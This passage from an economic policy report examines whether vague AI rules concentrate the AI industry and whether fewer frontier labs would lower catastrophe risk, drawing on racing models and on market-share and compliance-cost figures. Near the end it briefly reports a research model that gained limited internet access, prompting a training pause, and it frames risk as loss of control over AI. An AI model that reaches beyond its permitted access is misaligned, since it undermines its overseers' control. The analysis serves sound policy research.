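The studies that measure concentration most directly are poor at isolating the effect of ambiguity. *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws* (Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, 2026) isolates it best, though it does not concern concentration. Giommoni and colleagues analysed all of Italy's legislation and measured legal uncertainty by how likely lower courts and the supreme court are to disagree. Disagreement is more likely in cases about badly drafted laws, and it also differs from court to court. A reform that merged courts assigned some firms to a new one, which changed how predictable rulings were for those firms. The national laws stayed the same, so strictness and paperwork were roughly constant. Firms that faced more uncertainty invested less and grew more slowly. Giommoni and colleagues estimate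 that Italy's GDP would be about 5 percent higher if its laws were as clearly drafted as its constitution.

Unpredictable courts may also be slow or badly run, so some of the effect may not come from ambiguity. Concentration would rise only if small firms lost more than large ones, and the main results don't show whether they did because they are averages over firms.

In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) study what happens when several American agencies regulate the same subject. They sorted the Federal Register from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, measured how the agencies divided each topic, and matched the topics to companies' annual reports. They hold the amount of regulatory text constant, so their results do not simply reflect more rules. Companies under more fragmented regulation have higher overheads, lower profits and slower growth. The published version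 (Kalmenovitz et al., 2025) reports that fragmentation also deters new firms and makes small firms more likely to leave. The harm is smaller where agencies write documents together, which suggests that contradictions between rules do more harm than duplication. Contradictory rules, like a vague rule, leave a company unsure how to comply, but the remedy for contradictions is coordination between agencies rather than better drafting.

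Ash, Morelli and Vannoni studied American state laws from 1965 to 2012 and found that additional legislation increased growth, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do more laws boost economic growth?* (2025). The gain came from clauses that specify what happens in particular circumstances, and it was larger where the local economy was more uncertain and where businesses had to make investments tied to a specific partner. Detailed laws can apparently help by leaving partners less to fight over later. This is evidence that clarity helps investment, but it doesn't show which firms benefit.

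Singla's comparison with abandoned proposals ranks fourth. Singla found that rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. A proposal creates policy uncertainty without any compliance cost, so this suggests that the cost of settled rules concentrates industries and the mere prospect of rules does not. However, companies may have expected many of these proposals to fail, and none of them was a vague rule in force. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (2023) hints that uncertainty may matter after all. It found that the burden of federal paperwork cuts investment most at companies that are short of money or whose investments are hard to reverse, which its author reads as a sign of uncertainty. This evidence is indirect because paperwork is mostly a settled cost.

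The GDPR studies rank next, with the website study first among them because it is the only one that shows companies choosing large suppliers over small ones within days, while the meaning of the law was still unsettled. The app and profit studies compare the years before and after a law that was at once vague, strict and expensive. The American studies of compliance costs across all regulation rank last on this question, although they are the best evidence that the costs of regulation fall unevenly by company size.

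## How much of the AI industry's concentration rules could explain

Singla attributed about a third of the rise in American market power to regulation, but most of the industries in that study had been under federal rules for decades. AI companies became large within a few years, while most AI safety rules were still bills. The rules can explain the industry's concentration only if complying with them is expensive compared with the other costs of building and selling AI.

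### Concentration by layer in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that these five, the largest frontier developers, together probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity.

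Sales of access to models are more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by a venture capital firm, estimates that Anthropic received 55 percent of what businesses spent on building models into their own software, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. These three companies alone took the HHI from

1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

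to

3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067.

All other suppliers would add at most 144 points to the first figure and 25 to the second. Both totals are far above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Menlo Ventures owns shares in Anthropic, and a survey by another investor, a16z, ranks OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of spending. A 56 percent share alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the market is highly concentrated in both surveys, though the leading company differs.

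Open-weight models handle 19 percent of American businesses' AI use, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), but receive only 4 percent of the spending. Price accounts for the difference. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, which gives open models a share of

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 percent.

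Spending on open models is as concentrated as spending on closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi accounts for 61 percent of it, DeepSeek 15, Z.ai's GLM 11, Meta's Llama 7 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, for an HHI of about 4,125. These figures probably miss businesses that download a model and run it on their own machines. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern for 2025, when many more developers made open models than closed ones, but very few of the open-model developers attracted users.

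Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the gap on private data is probably more accurate.

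Concentration among AI applications varies by product. Businesses spend about $77 billion a year on AI applications, including $34 billion on coding tools. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies split 70 percent of the coding market. Menlo Ventures found that spending on the frontier laboratories' own coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on other companies' tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. This raised the laboratories' share from about 23 percent to 71 percent. Other applications have more suppliers. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 50 AI products with yearly revenue above $100 million, although some were model services, not applications.

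### Causes that need no safety rule

Computing is the largest barrier to entry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, which would cover about four days at the 2026 rate. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion before it opens.

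A newcomer would have to pay for more than a single training run, because it would have failures of its own. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on things such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

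Much of this spending is a fixed cost, like the cost of a legal opinion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. If Anthropic's split is similar, it pays around $20 billion a year for research computing however many customers it has. The usual argument about fixed compliance costs therefore also applies to computing, where the costs are far larger.

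Few companies can raise that much money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share filing, lists $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing.

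Cloud companies supply much of that computing, and some compete with their customers. Anthropic has commitments to Amazon and Google, and Google sells models that rival Anthropic's. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A start-up without a partner of that size has to find its chips elsewhere.

Talent and data also favour the leaders. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff, and large developers can outbid small ones for those staff. Zeytoon-Nejad adds that AI systems improve with use and feedback, so a company with more customers can learn faster. But data can also protect smaller firms. A hospital software company, for example, may hold medical records that no model maker can get, and it can use them to adapt someone else's model.

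However, companies that follow the leaders can save a great deal. Denain and Wu found that over about a year, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research computing, or 3 to 4 percent of what OpenAI spent. The two companies could skip some experiments because others had already shown what works. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train MiniMax's own models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 now leads open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

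### Compliance costs beside these budgets

The official European estimates are old but still useful for scale. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 to supply. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated that a quality management system, which the Act requires of providers, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance comes to about €400,000, which matches the highest estimate that *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites.

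These estimates predate the final text and the technical standards, so they can't reflect how much trouble companies have with terms such as "acceptable" risk. They show that most of the cost comes with the first product. A company that already runs a quality system, as makers of medical devices must, would pay perhaps €14,500 for a new product, while one starting from nothing could pay almost thirty times as much.

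The table sets compliance costs against what different companies spend or earn. The compliance teams are hypothetical, at $500,000 a person.

| Company | Yearly budget | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2026 | $40 billion on computing | $50 million (team of 100) | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion on research computing | $50 million (team of 100) | 1% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million on research computing | $5 million (team of 10) | 3.5% |
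| 40-person maker of hiring software | €6 million in revenue | €9,000–14,500 (quality system exists) | 0.2% |
| The same company | €6 million in revenue | about €415,000 (new quality system) | 7% |

Economists often can't put a reliable figure on the costs and benefits of AI rules. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) considers break-even analysis for such cases, a way to work out how large an unknown cost would have to be to change the decision. Compliance would have to cost $400 million a year, enough to employ 800 specialists at $500,000 each, to reach even 1 percent of Anthropic's computing bill. Only the largest European fines are on the same scale as the company's other costs. A fine of 3 percent of its current annual revenue of about $67 billion would be $2 billion.

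For the maker of hiring software, 7 percent of revenue could equal its entire profit. Only part of that cost would come from vague wording. If the share were a third, as it was for the hypothetical start-up at the beginning of this report, it would come to about €140,000, or the salary of one or two engineers.

### Figures from interested parties

The most quoted American figures come from the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) start from a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, that the state's original AI act would reduce employment by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion by 2030. The Chamber used similar assumptions in REMI, a commercial model of the economy, to estimate the effects if the whole country adopted the law. It found that small businesses' AI investment could slow by 0.17 percent, with a loss of 92,000 jobs. If productivity also fell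 by 1 percent, as the institute projected for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output.

The second result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1 percent fall in productivity, which nobody could have observed because that law never took effect. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so a 1 percent fall in productivity should cost about $300 billion, nearly six times the Chamber's figure. Colorado has fewer than one in fifty Americans, so its 40,000 jobs would scale up to more than two million, not 713,000. Some of that gap makes sense, because a state can lose jobs to its neighbours more easily than a country can, but that means part of Colorado's projected loss is jobs that would have moved rather than vanished.

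The first result looks too large. If a 0.17 percent cut in small businesses' AI investment destroys 92,000 jobs, then by the same ratio, all of that investment supports 54 million jobs, about a third of American employment.

Crenshaw and Richards also say that California's new rules will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year, and that 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would face significant costs to operate in every state. The $16,000 covers privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as rules on automated decisions. They warn that a coffee shop owner would think twice about using AI to expand across state lines, but California's rules on automated decisions apply only above size limits that hardly any coffee shop would reach. A covered company with $28 million in revenue would spend less than 0.1 percent of it on complying with the rules.

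The quoted survey results are more believable, but they measure intentions. A third of small business owners said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's. These owners mostly use AI rather than develop it, so if they cut back, demand for AI products would fall, but the companies that make them would not necessarily become more concentrated.

Large companies have published big compliance figures too. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, by a think tank that opposes such rules, reports that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, that would cost $118 million. Smaller rivals paid nothing because the law doesn't apply to them. ITIF also says that Microsoft, one of the largest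 companies in the world, delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was uncertain how to comply with the same law.

### What size thresholds do

A rule that applies only to large firms puts them at a disadvantage, whereas the usual claim is that rules favor them. California's threshold of 10^26 operations exempts almost every developer. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their top speed during most training. At 25 percent and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million. (The earlier figure of $5.6 million for 10^25 operations assumed full speed.) MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $225 million on all their research computing in the periods they disclosed, so neither could have crossed the threshold on those budgets.

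The European threshold of 10^25 operations offers much less protection. Reaching it costs about $22 million at the same speed and price. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs and Z.ai about $27 million, spread over several models. Either could have reached the threshold by putting most of that money into one model. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies every year.

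Thresholds can also discourage growth, as they did among banks that stayed just below $10 billion in assets. Suppose a company whose revenue passes $500 million takes on new duties that cost $10 million a year, and that it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Staying below $500 million pays only if the company would otherwise have sold less than $550 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so it would have little reason to hold back. The incentive is stronger for a company that grows 5 percent a year, as many older software firms do but few AI developers do.

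Limits on computing are easier to avoid than limits on revenue. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could cut it to just under 10^25 and lose little performance. It could also move effort into research, because experiments on other models generally don't count towards the limit. In all three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took less than a quarter of research computing. A cluster of training runs just below 10^25 would be a sign of avoidance.

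Exempting a small company from a rule doesn't protect it if its customers ask for the paperwork anyway. A large employer responsible for its hiring software will probably send the same questionnaire to every supplier, large or small. If a start-up has 30 such customers and each yearly questionnaire takes ten hours at $100 an hour, it spends $30,000 a year on a rule that doesn't apply to it. A large supplier can write one standard reply and reuse it. Vague rules make this worse, because customers who are unsure what the law requires have reason to ask for more. Websites reacted similarly to the GDPR, dropping small vendors and keeping Google.

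### Effects that pass between layers

Rules on one layer of the AI supply chain can help or hurt companies in another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that owns a foundation model and two firms that compete to sell products built on it. The firms clean their own data and pay the provider a fee to fine-tune the model, then another fee each time customers use it. Better fine-tuning makes a better product, so the provider earns more when the firms compete on quality.

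The model compares three policies. Measures that strengthen price competition between the two firms, such as clearer price labels, benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. They can also raise the firms' profits at the provider's expense. Subsidies for computing benefit consumers only when those costs are low. Measures that strengthen competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims, always benefit consumers. They also raise the provider's profits and lower the firms' profits.

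Qian and colleagues' model does not include AI safety rules, but some rules would have similar effects. If a clear rule made every maker of hiring software publish its accuracy on the same test, buyers could easily compare products. The makers would then have to spend more on fine-tuning, and the model provider would collect the fees. Under a vague rule, each maker could choose its own test, and products would be harder to compare. If Qian and colleagues are right about quality competition, a clear rule could shift more profit to the large model makers than a vague one would. This is a speculative use of their result. Their model has a single provider and a fixed number of firms, so it doesn't account for firms entering or leaving the market. Real firms can also switch to open models at less than a fifth of the price.

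Qian and colleagues also find that as computing gets cheaper, the provider's profits rise but the two firms' profits may fall. Application developers could therefore come under pressure from their suppliers even if the rules don't change.

Frontier developers' compliance costs barely affect the prices application developers pay. If Anthropic spent $50 million on compliance and passed all of it on, a million tokens that cost 70 cents would cost about 0.05 cents more. Paperwork could matter more. A cautious seller of high-risk software in Europe, such as a hiring tool, may choose a large closed provider, which must document its models, over an open one that is exempt from doing so. Vague rules on hiring tools could therefore concentrate the market for models. There is no sign of this so far. Open models' share of American business use rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, but most of the relevant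 rules start in 2027 or later.

### Verdicts by layer

Rules explain almost none of the concentration among frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already received 88 percent of business spending on model access in 2025, before California's law took effect. Over the following year Google's share fell by more than half, though it should have grown if rules favoured companies that can afford lawyers. Customers moved to the models they thought best, and the rules had little effect on which models those were.

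If vague rules come to matter at the frontier, they will probably do so by delaying releases rather than by adding legal costs. Businesses pay about five times as much per token for models that are perhaps four to ten months ahead. A developer that held a model back for two months because it was unsure what the law required could lose much of its lead to a less cautious rival. That would change which company leads without obviously reducing the number of leading companies.

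The effect on open-weight makers so far is also small, though less certain. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, yet Chinese models take 89 percent of American business spending on open models. Low prices and good models explain that better than any law does. But these developers have research budgets in the low hundreds of millions or less, so a compliance team is a noticeable expense, and the European threshold can cover them whatever they earn. Doubt about their responsibility for copies that other people modify may also discourage Western start-ups from entering the market, which would not appear in sales figures.

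Rules explain little of today's concentration among application developers, because the main rules are not yet in force. Coding tools, where concentration has risen most, are not on the list of high-risk uses.

If companies are already acting on rules they expect, established suppliers should be doing especially well in personnel software, which the new laws target. Menlo Ventures reports that these suppliers are gaining share there and now hold 68 percent of sales. But they are also gaining in data science and IT software, where they hold 88 and 91 percent and the new laws mostly don't apply. Their existing customers and data are a simpler explanation for their gains in all three markets.

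Vague rules are most likely to raise concentration in hiring, lending and medical software after 2027. A first-year cost of up to 7 percent of revenue could lead some small companies to sell to a larger one or avoid these products. The effect on the whole industry would still be small. Menlo Ventures estimates annual spending on health care applications, excluding the laboratories' own products, at $3.7 billion, about a ninth of what businesses spend on coding tools.

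## How having fewer AI developers could lower risk

Vague rules are most likely to push out small makers of hiring, lending and medical software, but the safety case for fewer developers is about the companies that train the most capable models. The argument is that racing leads developers to spend less on safety. Researchers have modeled such races several times since 2013, and in most of these models, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. The numbers in them are illustrative, because nobody has yet observed a race to very powerful AI from start to finish.

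### Why more rivals mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

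Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team therefore stops cutting when se/μ equals 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

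or complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. A team with one chance in five of winning pays for its own carelessness only one time in five, while each cut helps it as much as before.

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. If three teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 33 percent, more than it would fall if one team were removed.

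In the model, however, more teams can be safer when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. When skill counts for less (μ = 1), the chance is 56 percent with two teams and 72 percent with five. The case for fewer developers is therefore strongest if a company can gain a large advantage by skipping precautions.

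In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects a loss but races anyway, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt it as much as its own.

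Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, each may use part of the extra money or computing power for safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry of two or three firms and help in an industry of ten. It is hard to tell whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, since that number depends on how valuable and how dangerous companies expect AGI to be.

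### Gan's numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the number of labs could affect risk. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to build up safety knowledge. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything.

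Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers this sum by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, is the share of its rewards' value that a lab loses by collecting them a month later. κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the main commercial prize by e^κ. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end of the takeoff. Labs keep the rest if there is no catastrophe, whether or not they win the prize.

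The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by arriving a month sooner. The lab gains r from the earlier reward, plus κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. The extra danger threatens every lab's business, but each lab counts only its own, which is one Nth of the total. For a delay to be worthwhile, it must therefore reduce the danger N times as much as it would if the lab counted every lab's loss. Multiplying the gain by N gives the formula.

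In Gan's main case there are three labs, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half, so the hurdle is

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab can gain on another, and the labs together take all of the danger into account. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent, about 1/33 of the hurdle when labs race. The table shows the results.

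| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
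| Three labs, common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumed the 75 percent, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also reports a case that starts from 25 percent, in which a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent and so removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If the starting probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that limit, so someone who shares their view cannot scale the table down to fit it.

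### Losing a competitor or binding them all

On these figures, going from three labs to two removes 22 percentage points of risk, while a common rule without a deadline removes 69. Most of the difference comes from the length of the delay. The rule stretches the takeoff to almost six years and nearly stops capability research, and few governments would keep that up for long. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the rule lowers the risk to 47 percent. Losing a competitor delays the takeoff by about 10 months and lowers the risk to 53 percent. In Gan's model, losing a competitor helps only because the remaining labs slow down, and a rule can set the pace directly while leaving all three labs in business.

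With one lab, the second term of the formula disappears and the hurdle falls to r, so a monopolist would choose the same pace as three labs under a common rule. Going from three labs to two removes 22 points of risk, and going from two to one removes another 47. Compared with three labs, having two therefore brings only about a third of the benefit of having one.

Halving how much a head start matters lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing a lab does. Gan suggests that head starts matter less when customers can easily switch to a later model. Rules that make switching easier, which are normally part of competition policy, might therefore make a race less intense without reducing the number of labs.

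Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk falls only to 53.6 percent, because the labs offset part of the added safety by going faster, raising their research share to 75 percent. The White House Accord requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in this model. One lab slowing down alone also achieves little. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk is still 57 percent.

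Gan finds that under open source, with every lab immediately publishing all its findings about capabilities, the labs choose the same pace as under a common rule. The risk is then 6 percent, even though no lab has merged or closed. No lab can get ahead, so moving faster brings no advantage. Each lab's research also speeds up the others, so a lab that pushes harder brings forward the whole industry's danger and takes all of that danger into account.

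Real open releases fall far short of this. With Gan's κ, even a four-month lag, about the shortest estimate for today's open-weight models, multiplies the leader's odds by about 1.35, so some of the incentive to race would remain. A company can also publish a model's parameters without revealing how it trained the model. The paper leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. It treats the danger as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count what criminals might do with published models.

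When a lab disappears in Gan's comparison, each remaining lab keeps the computing power it had, as if the third lab's chips had left the industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total computing power fixed, which is closer to what happens in a merger, or when a failed lab's staff and chips go to its rivals. In both models, having fewer labs is safer, but a merged lab with twice the computing power might also be able to go faster.

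### When two companies slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so the labs cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

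The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two limits. The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow if both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety. Below it, a firm would rather race forever than keep pace with safety, so permanent restraint fails. The higher limit is (1 − g)α, a firm's gain from racing when its rival is racing. This gain is larger because the firm also avoids falling behind. Above this limit, constant racing is no longer stable, but restraint is. Between the limits, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

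If α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half the top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At nine tenths of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm gives up less by waiting for safety to advance.

This is more hopeful than Tan's model, in which the size of the disaster doesn't affect each player's decision because somebody will deploy anyway. Two competitors that both see a grave danger can hold each other back without a merger. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree on how dangerous AI is, while real companies disagree about it.

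An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models how far two firms push a technology before they stop permanently. With perfect information about each other, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. In one example, the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. A firm whose rival never gets going stops after 1.9 units, with about a 44 percent chance of disaster along the way. Two evenly matched rivals can both continue to 3.5 units, which raises the chance to about 78 percent. Competition between just two firms can thus account for much of the danger. This agrees with Gan's formula, in which going from two firms to one brings the largest gain.

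Real companies also learn late what their rivals are doing. When news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race forever, because a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on unaware. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. If firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, and only much better monitoring makes it safe to stop first.

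### What companies have done

The leaders of the largest labs describe their position much as it appears in these models. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as *Racing to Ruin* reports. By September, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a call for tools to pace AI development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Statements like these are easy to make, so the companies' actions are better evidence.

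In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which critics cited in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. In a race, a company whose rivals had made no such promise would be tempted to do the same, but the decision alone doesn't prove that competition was the reason.

Some developers have also shown restraint without waiting for a law or for their rivals. OpenAI reported in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks.

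Gan's κ helps to explain how labs can pause and still race. An 11-day delay would lower a lab's odds against an evenly matched rival by less than 3 percent, a six-week delay by about 10 percent, and a one-year delay by about 60 percent. Labs can therefore pause briefly without losing much ground, especially after an embarrassing incident, but the long delays that lower the risk most in the model would put them far behind. This makes the two pauses weak evidence against the race argument.

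### Supervising and coordinating a few companies

People who favour fewer developers also expect a small industry to be easier to monitor. A regulator with 60 qualified evaluators could assign 20 to each of three labs, but only 6 to each of ten. This advantage is smaller if the three labs are larger and each trains more models. Still, expertise is scarce, and three sites are easier to secure than ten.

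A small group of labs should also find it easier to agree to slow down. Suppose that a lab will slow down only if all its rivals do, and that each rival has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. A lab with one rival can then be 90 percent sure that its rival will slow down, while a lab with four rivals can be only 66 percent sure that all of them will.

Better supervision can sometimes make a race more dangerous by revealing how capable each team is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2 take full precautions if nobody knows anyone's capabilities. If everyone's capabilities become public, the chance of disaster rises to 42 percent, because the leader takes fewer precautions whenever the second team is close behind. In contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain when firms hide their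 internal models until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. The longer progress stays hidden, the harder restraint becomes. They suggest that outside evaluators inside the labs, such as the research group METR, could shorten this delay.

The two results differ because teams in the older model choose their precautions once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that speeds up. Real companies can respond to each other over months and years, so the newer model is probably the better guide, and it favours disclosure.

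American competition law hinders some cooperation between AI companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even a mistaken fear of antitrust action can deter companies from working together on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what the law allows. That same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000.

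Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to some kinds of cooperation than to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a joint pilot, and six large companies share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An agreement to pause training is harder to defend because it resembles an agreement between competitors to limit output, a concern Felstead discusses. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal, but an agreement between labs on development speed might not qualify.

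A merger would let two labs coordinate without an agreement between competitors, but the same authorities would presume it harmful. The presumption starts at a 100-point increase in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. By Menlo Ventures' estimates of spending on access to models, a merger of OpenAI and Google would raise the index by 2 × 31 × 9 = 558 points, and a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise it by 3,410.

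A law that applies to all the companies avoids both problems, because they would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement among themselves. They also wouldn't have to trust one another, provided that someone checks that they comply. The law would need clear wording. If "appropriate pace" could mean either of two speeds, each company would fear that its rivals had chosen the faster one, and would have a reason to choose it too.

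### Rivals abroad

If American rules cause labs to merge or close, foreign developers remain in the race. Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose three American labs are racing one equally strong foreign lab. If two of the American labs merge, the risk falls from 81 to 75 percent. Without the foreign lab, the same merger would lower it from 75 to 53 percent. With two foreign labs, the merger would not change the risk, because the four remaining labs would still spend as much as they can on research.

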